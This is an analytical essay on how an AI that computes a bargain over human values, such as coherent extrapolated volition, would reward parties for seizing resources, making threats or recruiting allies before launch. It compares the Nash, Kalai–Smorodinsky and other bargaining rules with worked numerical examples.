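# Incentives to accumulate power before an AI that bargains over human values is launched

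## What a computed bargain is and why its starting point matters

A computed bargain is an agreement that an artificial intelligence (AI) calculates on behalf of people or groups with different values and then acts on, without those people negotiating in person. The idea comes up in discussions of what a very capable AI should do when the people it affects want different things. It draws on bargaining theory, the part of game theory that deals with how parties split the gains from cooperating. In that theory, what a party gets from an agreement depends on its starting point, which is what it would have had without one. Suppose the AI works out each party's starting point from the state of the world at launch, when it reads its inputs, computes the bargain and begins to act on it. A party can then get a better deal by seizing resources, winning allies or preparing threats before launch.

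### Why let a machine strike the bargain

The obvious values to give a powerful AI are its builder's own. *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) gives three reasons why someone might not do that. They may lack the power to, they may object on principle to imposing their values on everyone else, or they may see that if many people try it, the result is a destructive fight over who builds the AI first. One alternative is to draw on everybody's values, as in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. That leaves open how to combine conflicting values.

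Voting is one way to combine people's values, but a simple ballot records only which option people prefer, not how strongly. Bargaining theory also uses the strength of preferences, which is why Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, tried it on the related problem of one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, treating the theories as the bargainers. In one of their examples, three options score 1, 0.7 and 0 under the first theory and 0, 0.7 and 1 under the second. A coin toss between the two extreme options has an expected score of 0.5 under each theory. The middle option scores 0.7 under both, and bargaining with equal weights selects it.

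Rivals who care nothing for each other's values can still have reason to bargain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have even odds of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the future against all others. The winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each side values every tenfold increase in its resources equally (logarithmic utility), the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an even split would give it 5,000.

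One reason to have an AI calculate a bargain is that people are bad at it. *The Bargaining Problem*, the 1950 paper in which Nash laid down the modern theory, assumes two highly rational individuals with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. Real negotiators fall far short of this. An AI with good information about what everyone wants might come closer, and so might reach the arrangement that people would have agreed to in an idealised bargaining process, which *Resource Rational Contractualism* describes as a recurrent ideal in moral theory. The other reason is that AI could help enforce the deal. No authority stands above the great powers to hold them to a deal, but Forethought suggests that they could jointly build an impartial military force controlled by AI systems bound to the deal's terms. It is far from clear whether anyone could build such a force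 or would trust it, and Forethought's essay is only "more hopeful than not" about enforcement.

AI is already used in bargaining on a much smaller scale. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) describes AI agents working as intermediaries in supply-chain contracting, radio spectrum allocation, legal disputes and diplomatic coordination, and develops a method for computing the Nash bargaining solution.

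### What the computation needs

The AI needs five inputs: a list of the parties, a utility function for each party, the set of feasible outcomes, a disagreement point, and a bargaining rule. A utility function is a numerical scale of how much a party values each outcome. The disagreement point, written d = (d1, d2, …), is what each party is assumed to get if there is no agreement. The bargaining rule is a formula that picks one feasible agreement given the disagreement point. Some versions also give each party a weight. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, the weight is the probability that the person assigns to each moral theory. If the parties are groups of people, it might be each group's head count.

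The disagreement point rules out any agreement that leaves a party worse off than it would be without one. Among the remaining agreements, it favours the party with less to gain, since that party can more easily walk away.

Across a real negotiating table there is usually some fact about what happens when talks fail. Esteban, in *A Theory of Agreements in the Shadow of Conflict*, builds this in directly, by letting the disagreement point depend on how an open conflict between the parties would end. In a computed bargain nobody is at the table and no talks can break down, so a designer has to choose the point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same gap and list several candidates:

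- the "anti-utopia" point, which gives every player the worst feasible outcome by its own lights;
- the "random dictator" point, which is what the players could expect from a lottery that hands the whole decision to one of them;
- a point fixed from outside, such as the result of doing nothing.

When the bargainers are moral theories, the choice of starting point depends on which one gives sensible moral advice. The parties to a computed bargain over the future would be states, companies, movements or individuals. Unlike moral theories, they can change their own circumstances between the scheme's announcement and its launch.

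### A worked example

Let two parties divide a future worth 100, and let each value every unit of it equally (linear utility). Without agreement they would get d1 and d2, which add up to less than 100 because conflict wastes some of the value. Agreement therefore creates a surplus of 100 − d1 − d2. Under the equal-gain rule, which gives each party the same gain over its disagreement payoff, each gets half of the surplus on top of what it would have had anyway. Party 1 ends up with

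d1 + (100 − d1 − d2)/2 = (100 + d1 − d2)/2.

Only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs affects the split. A party gains 0.5 by raising its own disagreement payoff by 1 or by destroying 1 of the other party's. Taking 1 from the other party does both, so it brings a gain of 1.

| What party 1 does before launch | d1 | d2 | Party 1 gets | Party 2 gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
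| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Builds up 10 of its own | 30 | 20 | 55 | 45 |
| Puts 10 of party 2's at risk | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Takes 10 from party 2 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 |

The example fixes the value of the future at 100. What people own now matters in it only because it changes what would happen without a deal. This is a fair simplification if the future is worth vastly more than anything people own today.

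The first of three ways to accumulate power is to gather resources, such as money, territory, computing power, weapons, or anything else that raises d1. At the extreme, a party with a decisive strategic advantage has d1 = 100 against d2 = 0, and it gets everything under the formula.

A threat is an ability to make disagreement worse for someone else, so party 1's threats work by lowering d2. Nash (1953) extended his theory to cover threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. A threat benefits the party that holds it even if it is never carried out. In the third row of the table, party 1 might have built a weapon that it would use only if no bargain took effect. The bargain does take effect, so party 1 never uses the weapon, but it still gets 5 extra units for owning it. Threats can also bring gains under rules other than the equal-gain rule. The online essay *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining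 Solutions??* describes a family of bargaining solutions whose payoffs come from games in which each coalition tries to maximise its own utility minus that of the opposite coalition, so hurting the other side counts for as much as helping one's own.

Allies are people or groups that the AI counts as being on a party's side. If both parties again start from 20, and party 1 gets the AI to recognise a third party that shares its values and holds nothing, the surplus of 60 splits three ways. Party 1's side gets 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 and party 2 gets 40, although nobody's resources have changed. Party 1 could get the same result without a real ally by registering itself as two groups of 10. More generally, under the Nash rule, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, a player with weight 2 gets what two copies of that player would get between them. This is a theorem of Ehud Kalai, which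 *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) recounts. A designer can stop parties from gaining by splitting themselves up if the total weight of each set of values is fixed, and the weighted Nash rule of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt has this property. But if that weight rises with the number of adherents, a party can still increase its side's share by recruiting real ones.

### Three baselines

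The baseline is the state of the world the AI uses to determine the disagreement point. A launch-day baseline uses what the parties hold at launch, and a backdated baseline uses what they held at a stated earlier date. A counterfactual baseline uses a world that did not occur, such as one in which nobody used force to improve a bargaining position.

Suppose that at some earlier date each party would have got 20 without an agreement. Since then party 1 has added 6 through its own work and taken 10 from party 2 by force, so at launch they would get 36 and 10 without an agreement. A launch-day baseline gives party 1 a share of 63. A baseline backdated to before the seizure gives party 1 a share of 50, which cancels both the theft and the honest work. A counterfactual baseline that removes only the seizure starts from 26 and 20 and gives party 1 a share of 53, but somebody has to establish what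 would have happened without the seizure.

Some disagreement points do not depend on what anyone holds. In this example, the anti-utopia point is zero for both parties, so the split is even whatever they have seized. With a random dictator chosen by lottery, each party expects 100 times its chance of winning. Holdings don't affect this figure either, but if those chances are proportional to each party's share of the population, a party that recruits 60 per cent of it gets 60, so parties still gain by recruiting allies.

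The case for a launch-day baseline over these alternatives is that it takes account of what the parties can do. A party that could get 60 by fighting will not accept 50 from a formula if it can stop the launch. How often this would constrain the bargain depends on the parties' attitude to risk. In Forethought's example, which uses logarithmic utilities, both powers prefer an even split to the gamble if each has between roughly 8 and 92 per cent odds of winning, which leaves a lot of room to depart from the balance of power. There would be much less room if the parties had linear utilities.

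### The argument in premises

The argument that a computed bargain rewards accumulation beforehand runs as follows.

1. A very capable AI will compute a bargain between parties with different values and act on it, and the parties will find the result hard to undo.
2. Under its bargaining rule, a party's share rises with its own disagreement payoff, with damage to the disagreement payoffs of others, or with the number of people or groups on its side.
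3. The AI reads these quantities from the world as it stands at launch.
4. The parties foresee this while they still have time to act.
5. They can add resources, allies or threats at a cost below what the bargain would pay for them.
6. No law, fear of retaliation or moral scruple outweighs that gain.

Each party therefore has reason to accumulate power before launch. If all of them do so equally, they will have spent effort without changing their shares.

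The first premise concerns proposals. Forethought's essay sketches a deal that the United States and China might make, but does not attribute any such plan to them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) cites two company initiatives as first steps towards democratic control of AI, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. Both ask members of the public for their views, but neither divides anything according to what the participants would get if they failed to agree, so the participants have no disagreement point to improve.

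The remaining premises do not require the bargain to happen only once. Forethought warns that when a power-sharing deal has a fixed term, the parties might "race for the strongest bargaining position" as the term nears its end, which could unravel the existing deal.

The claim that a computed bargain would encourage races and coups needs a seventh premise, that the parties would have less reason to accumulate power if no bargain were coming. The linear example only partly supports this premise. Without a bargain, party 1 gets d1, so an extra unit of its own is worth 1 to it, twice what the unit is worth under the bargain. A unit taken from party 2 is worth 1 in both cases. Destroying a unit of party 2's is worth nothing to party 1 without the bargain and 0.5 with it. In this example, the prospect of a bargain halves the reward for building, leaves the reward for theft unchanged, and creates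 a reward for destruction. The example probably overstates the last effect, since weakening a rival often improves one's own chances in a fight and so would have been worth something anyway.

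## The argument in writings on AI values

The worry that people will fight before the AI is launched dates back to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he meant to prevent such a fight. Critics later pointed out that CEV leaves people other things to fight over.

### Removing the motive to fight

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) lists seven motivations for its proposal. The fifth is to avoid creating "a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", the procedure the AI runs first to work out what people would want. This is the same fear as in John's argument, that programmers who write in their own values give everyone else a reason to build the AI first.

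Yudkowsky argues that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagines asking a third party whether the programmers should listen to Dennis, a man who thinks he ought to own the world. The third party can't recommend himself instead, because Yudkowsky will delete his name from any advice before reading it. The third party can only recommend a general policy, and Yudkowsky thinks the policy people could accept on those terms is to extrapolate everyone's volition.

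He then applies this to an unpromising case that people sometimes asked him about, in which al-Qaeda programmers write an AI. His first reply is that they would botch it, as most people would, and tile the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. But if they could solve the technical problems and were cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, they might ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. The American would ignore advice to implement the Qur'an. He would accept only advice that he would also want them to follow, which rules out extrapolating the wishes of only Muslims or only Americans. Both projects would therefore include everyone in the world.

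The programmers in this example also notice that only a quarter of the world is Muslim. Yudkowsky has them ask for a deeper extrapolation, in the hope that everyone will eventually accept Islam. They could equally well try to raise the proportion of Muslims before launch, but he does not discuss this.

He applies the argument only to the cautious projects that remain after setting aside every project run by a Dennis and every project too reckless to doubt itself. On whether those remaining projects would have anything to fight over, he writes "I honestly don't know", adding that as long as they didn't know either, they could agree not to care. This is a much weaker claim than that CEV removes the motive to fight, since the projects he sets aside are the most likely to start a fight.

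The philosopher Nick Bostrom restates the aim in *Superintelligence* (2014). If a project commits itself to CEV, its builders get little more influence over the future than anybody else, so there is less to win by finishing first. He adds that people who are sure their views are correct should expect the extrapolation to arrive at those views, and so should expect to give nothing up. Both points depend on rivals believing the builders' promise and on people trusting the extrapolation more than they trust a victory of their own side.

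Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later restatement for an online reference site, addresses the first of these by suggesting that people set up commitment mechanisms and checks in advance. It counts early agreement as one of CEV's main advantages, because people find it easier to agree on a procedure before anyone knows what it will produce. But early agreement also gives everyone more time to work out what the procedure will measure and to act on that knowledge, a drawback the page does not mention.

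### What the head count leaves open

Yudkowsky would base the first run on "humanity's billions as they exist today", and its result would determine whether to include anyone else, such as chimpanzees. This is most naturally read as counting whoever is alive when the AI is launched. Arbital more explicitly takes "the people who are still alive" as the base.

The 2004 paper does not specify a disagreement point. If the extrapolation turns out too chaotic, the AI is supposed to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely. But the paper does not use what each person or group would get in that event as the baseline for measuring their gains. Money, territory and weapons therefore have no direct effect on anyone's share. Of the three ways to accumulate power, only gathering allies clearly helps.

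A faction could gain a great deal by recruiting supporters before launch. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" describes coherence, roughly the strength of agreement among people's extrapolated wishes, as rising with the number who agree and with how strongly they feel. The majority does not always prevail, since a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Yet Yudkowsky also considers a world in which 80 per cent of people are selfish even after extrapolation, and he accepts as "a real possibility" that they would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. In that case, a faction above some threshold size could rewrite the rules and take everything, so the last few recruits needed to reach that threshold would be worth far more than the rest.

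Arbital proposes a safeguard for this case. The AI first computes the extrapolated volition of everyone on Earth, then computes a second one for the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much each contributed. The contributors' extrapolated volition can only accept or reject the first result. If it rejects that result, the AI tries again, discarding any part of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if it had unchecked power. If the contributors' volition rejects the new result too, the AI shuts down.

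This gives contributors a veto, so power over the project is worth having after all. Yudkowsky recognizes part of the danger and would remove strategic thinking from the contributors' extrapolated judgment, so that they could not reject an acceptable result in the hope of a better fallback. That stops people from bargaining with the veto inside the computation, but it doesn't stop someone from giving the project a lot of money beforehand to get a larger part of the veto.

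### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

Wei Dai (2010), in *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, illustrated the head count with a story set in 2045. Dr. Evil is losing a race to build the first superhuman AI. His rival, the Singularity Institute (which published Yudkowsky's paper), is doing final tests on its AI and will start CEV in a week. Dr. Evil can scan a brain and run it as software, but too slowly to produce a competing AI.

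Then he remembers that CEV will give all humans equal weight, and he thinks a scanned human surely counts as human. If he made a trillion copies of himself and there were nine billion other people, they would have about 0.9 per cent of the weight. He has storage for only a few hundred copies, but a trillion identical files compress to little more than the size of one. The AI might not count identical copies as separate people, so he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The compressed archive still fits, and he waits for launch.

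Dr. Evil changes the world that his rival's AI is about to read, using trivial resources compared with what he stands to gain. He does this without catching up with his rival, breaking into the AI or telling it anything false. Party 1 used the same method in the earlier example when it registered itself as two groups, but Dr. Evil does it a trillion times.

Wei Dai explained in the discussion below the story that he wanted to cast doubt on preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, counting everyone equally. He was not forecasting anything. The story shows that counting people on launch day leaves a loophole, but it is no evidence of how many people would use it, because Wei Dai chose the villain's motives, the technology and the week's notice.

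The same distortion can arise without anyone intending it. One commenter imagined a scientist who knows nothing of CEV and copies himself into trillions of branches, each testing one hypothesis. The AI happens to be launched before he merges them again. The commenter also gave the examples of high birth rates in some cultures and ideas that happen to be popular on the day of launch.

Copying himself might not help Dr. Evil, because if each copy wants to rule the universe in person, he has created a trillion rivals. But as wedrifid replied, he may only want the universe to follow his will, whoever is in charge, and then every copy helps. Vladimir_Nesov raised a deeper doubt, suggesting that extrapolation might make Dr. Evil's present intentions irrelevant, and that he might even prefer to undo the exploit. Yudkowsky had admitted that he didn't know the answer to this question. Extra copies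 help only where people's values still conflict after extrapolation, but people need only expect such a conflict for the incentive to exist before launch.

### Killing rivals instead

Another commenter pointed out that it would be easier for Dr. Evil to kill everyone who disagreed with him. Under a plain head count, a faction of n people facing m others has a share of n/(n + m), so multiplying its own numbers by ten gives it the same share as reducing everyone else's to a tenth. Copying requires human brain emulation, which nobody has achieved, whereas mass murder requires no new technology.

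A rule against counting near-identical copies would not remove the incentive to kill people before the AI is launched. Alexandros proposed that the AI learn what a human mind is from a sample of living people, then extrapolate every possible human mind. Copies would add nothing to such a sample, but he conceded that the proposal would leave "a window open to gaming by genocide", since killing a group could remove its kind of mind from the sample.

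Arbital's reasons for leaving out the dead make the problem worse. The page argues that the living are a simple and obvious group to agree on, and that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" for being excluded. This is reasonable for people who died long ago of natural causes. But under the same reasoning, victims of a pre-launch massacre lose their weight because they can no longer object. Yudkowsky's concern for the weak extends only to the living. He includes young children and uncontacted tribes, partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes.

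### Replies to the loophole

The most ambitious reply came from Mitchell_Porter, who denied that CEV means averaging the wishes of all existing humans. He argued that the method of aggregation should itself be extrapolated from how human minds make decisions, not chosen by a programmer. The AI would study human decision-making in the abstract, and might not need to examine many individual minds. If that is possible, adding a trillion copies of a person would barely change the result. Killing people would also have little effect on it, as long as the survivors had normal human minds.

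It is difficult to decide where to begin. Yudkowsky says that one "cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" and needs a well-defined first procedure, which has to be based on some particular people. The choice of people hardly matters if everyone shares a method for settling disagreements, but otherwise it determines the method. JGWeissman suggested having a small, selected group of moral philosophers settle the weighting rules, using their own extrapolated views on fairness. Others asked who would choose the philosophers. When someone else proposed asking everybody what is fair, Vladimir_Nesov imagined one of the clones replying that, as an actually evil person, he honestly considered his own supremacy fair.

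Scott Alexander suggested that an AI could deter mass self-cloning by committing itself to destroying the copies of anyone who had cloned himself a trillion times. People who understood this would not bother making the copies. Wei Dai asked whose values would make this commitment an improvement. If the AI takes its values from the launch-day population, and Dr. Evil and his copies already make up 99 per cent of it, then the AI has no reason to punish him. Alexander agreed that he had been wrong, and that the AI would stop anyone who tried the trick later but would not act against Dr. Evil. Any penalty has to come from the designers before launch, because an AI that gets all its standards from the launch-day population cannot also condemn the way somebody came to dominate that population.

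Weighting people by how much they differ from one another would also deal with the clones, who would together count for little more than one person. But PhilGoetz objected that this would give insane people great weight and homogeneous cultures very little, so that the basic precepts of Judaism, Christianity and Islam might each count as one person. It would also give movements a reason to make their followers superficially different, as Dr. Evil did with his unique experiences.

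Two further suggestions were to count the population as of an earlier date, which is a backdated baseline, and to ignore deliberate changes in it, which is a counterfactual baseline. Another commenter wondered about running CEV in secret and telling the public afterwards. Secrecy would work in that nobody can prepare for a launch they don't know about. But he admitted that he would be suspicious of any organisation that did this. Rivals who merely suspected a secret launch would also have a reason to fight over it, and CEV was supposed to avoid such fights.

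Arbital's safeguard is probably the closest thing to a defence in Yudkowsky's own writings. If the contributors' volition rejected a future run by Dr. Evil, the second attempt would exclude him and all his copies because they would ignore everyone else. The safeguard would not exclude a sincere movement that cares about outsiders and has doubled its numbers because it believes this would make the world better.

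### Counting heads or counting power

Equal weights create a different problem by taking influence away from the people most able to prevent the launch. A reader's comment on the Arbital page argues that if the purpose is to avoid conflict, the natural rule would be to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect, whereas equal weighting massively reduces the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The reader gives examples of what people might claim instead. Carol, who is rich, wants weights based on current influence, while Evelyn, who has many children, wants to include the people who would have existed in future generations. To the reader, none of these seems obvious enough for everyone to settle on.

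The reader accepts the response that nobody will care about shares in a rich enough future, but only for people who just want to live happy, normal lives. People who care what happens in the world at large would still care about their shares, because satisfying their preferences always takes some resources, however many there are.

According to Wei Dai, Roko, another LessWrong writer, had suggested that weighting volitions by geopolitical power might be necessary if major powers got involved, and Yudkowsky vehemently opposed any unequal weighting. Weighting by power involves the same tradeoff as a launch-day baseline, because it makes the powerful less likely to stop the launch but rewards them for gaining more power beforehand. The 2004 paper treats avoiding a fight as one aim, but people could fight over both whether to adopt the rule and what it will measure.

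### Claiming a better fallback and having one

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations, companies or individuals deciding whether to build one machine to act for both. If joint ownership is not attractive enough, they will build separate machines, and the question of whose values a shared machine should serve will not arise. Between states, building separately could mean an arms race with less time for safety.

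Critch asks what the machine's policy must look like if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. Such a policy puts a weight on each owner's expected utility and shifts the weights over time towards the owner whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Suppose the machine will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will see a red tint on the cake, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see a green one. Each gets 20 units of utility from half the cake and 30 from the whole cake. If the machine gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27 units, which is more than the 20 from an even split.

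This result does not specify the starting weights. A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob also meets the condition. To narrow the choice, Critch considers each party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, also called its disagreement payoff. One of the unsolved problems he notes is that Alice may exaggerate how good her alternative is so that Bob concedes her a higher weight.

Exaggeration is a different problem from arming. In the linear example, party 1 would gain as much from falsely claiming 10 extra units, if the AI believed it, as from really building them up. Lying takes fewer resources, but it can backfire, because no agreement seems worth making if the two claims add up to more than 100. More importantly, the two problems need different remedies. Critch points to the economic literature on incentive compatibility, which covers how to design rules under which people do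 best by reporting honestly. Such rules can stop a party from misstating its fallback, but they do not by themselves stop it from improving the fallback first and then reporting the truth.

Better measurement could strengthen the incentive to arm. An AI able to extrapolate what billions of people would want could probably also detect a bluff about a missile programme. That would make bluffing pointless and a real programme a safer investment, because its owner could count on getting credit for it. Dr. Evil's copies are also real, and he gives them separate experiences so that they will pass inspection.

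A note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital page in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with an objection to using the random-dictator lottery as the disagreement point. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad for the others as their own best future is good. If the others all want the same future, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of them, which is worse than nothing. They would do better to hand over the entire future in return for a promise not to build the hell. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason to reject the lottery as the disagreement point. He specifies that the preference is real and not a negotiating tactic, so a lie detector would not prevent the problem. A faction could exploit the rule by raising or recruiting people who sincerely want to harm its opponents.

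## How much a stronger starting position is worth under different bargaining rules

In the earlier linear example, a party that took one unit from its rival got one more unit of the future. With other utility functions, the gain depends heavily on the bargaining rule. If the parties care about proportional changes in their resources, a party that takes one unit can get 500 more units of the future under one rule and half a unit more under another.

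### The four rules

Let u1 and u2 be the utilities that two parties get from an agreement, and d1 and d2 their disagreement payoffs. Let b1 be party 1's ideal payoff, the most it could get from an agreement that leaves party 2 with at least d2, and let b2 be the same for party 2. Each rule selects a point on the efficient frontier, where neither party can gain without the other losing.

- Equal-gain rule: u1 − d1 = u2 − d2.
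- Nash rule: make (u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2) as large as possible.
- Kalai–Smorodinsky rule: (u1 − d1)/(b1 − d1) = (u2 − d2)/(b2 − d2).
- Equal-sacrifice rule: b1 − u1 = b2 − u2.

The disagreement payoffs appear directly in the equal-gain formula. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) points out that they affect the equal-sacrifice solution only through the ideal payoffs, because the most one party can get depends on the least the other will accept. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses both sets of payoffs, since its solution lies where a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point crosses the frontier. Anbarci and colleagues left the Nash rule out of their proofs because it was hard to compare algebraically, but in their simulations it behaved more like Kalai–Smorodinsky than like equal gain or equal sacrifice.

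Economists usually defend these rules with axioms. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) gives the standard axioms for the Nash rule, which is the only rule that is efficient, treats the parties symmetrically, does not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility, and gives the same answer when options it did not choose are removed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule replaces the last axiom with the requirement that a party not lose when its own best possibilities improve. None of these axioms is about arming, yet the rules reward it. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found that under the best-known rules, a party gets more if its own disagreement payoff rises and everything else stays the same. According to Bossert, the rules Thomson covered include the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gain rules.

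### Seizing five units

Suppose two parties each hold 10 units, which they keep as a fallback if they reach no agreement. The future is worth 10,000 units, and each party's utility is the natural logarithm (ln) of its resources. All four rules give each party 5,000 units. Now suppose party 1 seizes 5 units from party 2 before launch, so the fallbacks become 15 and 5. Let x be party 1's new share of the future.

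Under the equal-gain rule, ln x − ln 15 = ln(10,000 − x) − ln 5, so x/15 = (10,000 − x)/5 and x = 7,500. With logarithmic utilities, this rule always divides the future in proportion to the parties' fallback holdings.

The Nash rule maximises ln(x/15) × ln((10,000 − x)/5). Setting the derivative to zero gives

x ln(x/15) = (10,000 − x) ln((10,000 − x)/5).

This has to be solved numerically, and the answer is x ≈ 5,373.

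The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Party 1 could get at most 9,995, because party 2 would not accept less than 5, and party 2 could get at most 9,985. Their largest possible gains are therefore ln(9,995/15) ≈ 6.502 and ln(9,985/5) ≈ 7.599. Solving ln(x/15)/6.502 = ln((10,000 − x)/5)/7.599 gives party 1 x ≈ 5,272, and each party gets about 90 per cent of its largest gain.

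The equal-sacrifice rule requires ln 9,995 − ln x = ln 9,985 − ln(10,000 − x). The solution is x = 10,000 × 9,995/(9,995 + 9,985), or about 5,002.5.

The same steps give party 1's share if it builds 5 new units or destroys 5 of party 2's. The last column uses linear utility, for which all four rules give the same result.

| Party 1's action | Fallbacks | Equal-gain | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal-sacrifice | Linear utility, any rule |
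| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10, 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Builds 5 | 15, 10 | 6,000 | 5,145 | 5,106 | 5,001.3 | 5,002.5 |
| Destroys 5 | 10, 5 | 6,667 | 5,229 | 5,167 | 5,001.3 | 5,002.5 |
| Seizes 5 | 15, 5 | 7,500 | 5,373 | 5,272 | 5,002.5 | 5,005 |

Under the first three rules, party 1 gains more by destroying 5 of party 2's units than by building 5 of its own, because halving party 2's holdings is a larger proportional change than increasing party 1's by half. With linear utility, the two are worth the same.

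The rules stay in the same order even when the theft is much bigger. If party 1 took nine of party 2's ten units, it would get 9,500 under the equal-gain rule, 5,916 under Nash, 5,667 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and about 5,004 under equal sacrifice.

### Why curvature matters

With logarithmic utility, an extra unit is worth about 500 times as much to a party with 10 units as to a party with 5,000. The equal-gain rule requires u1 − u2 to equal d1 − d2, so the parties' utilities must differ by the same amount under the agreement as at their fallbacks. After the seizure that difference is ln 3. Seizing a few units is enough to create it when the parties are poor, but reproducing it when they are rich takes thousands of units. With linear utility a unit is worth the same at any level of wealth, so seizing 5 units raises a party's share under the agreement by only 5.

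Under the Nash rule, a head start matters less the more the parties stand to gain. If the future is worth only 100 units and the parties start with 15 and 5, party 1 gets 60 and party 2 gets 40. Party 1 has then doubled its resources twice and party 2 three times, so units multiplied by doublings are equal for both (60 × 2 = 40 × 3). In a larger future both parties have more doublings ahead of them, and party 1's share falls from 60 per cent of 100 units to 53.7 per cent of 10,000 and 52.3 per cent of a million. The number of units it gets beyond an even split still rises, from 10 to 373 to about 23,000. As the future grows, the seizure therefore becomes less rewarding to someone who cares about proportions and more rewarding to someone who counts units.

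Anbarci and colleagues derive a formula that shows why Kalai–Smorodinsky falls between the equal-gain and equal-sacrifice rules. When the parties start as equals, its response to a small change is a weighted average of the responses under those two rules. The weight on equal sacrifice is the fraction of its largest possible gain that each party gets, about 0.9 in the 10,000-unit example. A party that seizes a very small amount gains 500 units of the future per unit taken under the equal-gain rule and 0.5 under equal sacrifice. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky it therefore gains 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 0.5, or roughly 50, compared with 69 under Nash.

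A party with logarithmic utility would judge these returns by the proportional change in its resources, even though they are large relative to the units seized. Without a bargain, taking 5 units would multiply its resources by 1.5. With a bargain, the seizure would multiply its share by 1.5 under the equal-gain rule, 1.07 under Nash, 1.05 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 1.0005 under equal sacrifice. If the theft involves the same risk and effort either way, the prospect of a bargain leaves the motive to steal unchanged under the equal-gain rule and greatly weakens it under the others. As in the linear example, the bargain also creates a reward for sabotage, although under Nash that reward is only a 4.6 per cent larger share.

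The fallback might be a contest for everything. In Forethought's example of this, a probability p of winning is worth the same as a guaranteed 10,000^p units. If party 1 raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, the two parties' fallbacks become worth about 251 and 40 units. Party 1's share rises to 8,632 under the equal-gain rule, 5,939 under Nash, 5,732 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 5,054 under equal sacrifice. Under Nash, party 1 gains two and a half times as much from this ten-point increase as from seizing half the rival's present holdings in the earlier case.

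### Comparing utilities between parties

By these numbers, equal sacrifice is the best rule for discouraging arming, but both it and the equal-gain rule require a way to compare one party's utility with another's. Doubling all the values in a party's utility function does not change which outcomes and gambles that party prefers, and it does not change the answer under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. Doubling party 2's gain doubles the Nash product at every point without moving its maximum, and the factor of 2 cancels out of the Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions.

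The utility scale does not cancel out of the other two rules. Suppose the AI writes party 2's utility as 2 ln x instead of ln x, with fallbacks of 15 for party 1 and 5 for party 2. The equal-gain rule now gives party 1 about 9,872 units instead of 7,500, because party 2 needs far fewer resources to show the same gain. The equal-sacrifice rule gives party 1 about 3,824 instead of 5,002.5, because party 2's losses now look twice as large. This arbitrary change of scale moves both results by much more than most of the arming in the table does.

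*Rational Bargaining* (2026) describes the ideal point as an anchor for relating different agents' utilities, so a designer could use it to set the scale. But if the AI assigns 0 to each party's disagreement payoff and 1 to its ideal payoff, the equal-gains and equal-sacrifice rules both become the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. To keep the equal-sacrifice rule's low sensitivity to arming, the designer needs a scale that does not depend on the disagreement point. Measuring each party's utility as the logarithm of its resources would provide one, but this assumes that resources matter in the same way to parties with different values.

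Another option is to put all utilities on a common scale and maximise their sum without using a disagreement point. Nobody can then gain by improving their fallback, but somebody may do worse than with no deal. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example that scales two utility functions to equal variance. The outcome with the highest sum gives one party −1, although it could have had 0 without a compromise. A party in that position has a reason to stop the launch.

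### Choosing threats in advance

So far, party 1 has changed what it holds. In Nash's 1953 variable-threat model, the parties instead choose what they would do if talks failed. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes the model's two stages. Each player first chooses a threat. Then, knowing both threats, each demands an amount of utility. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they carry out their threats. Many pairs of demands could be stable, so Nash blurred the boundary between compatible and incompatible demands. Shrinking the blur towards zero selects the Nash rule's division. When an AI computes the bargain, it takes over the second stage, and the parties only choose their threats.

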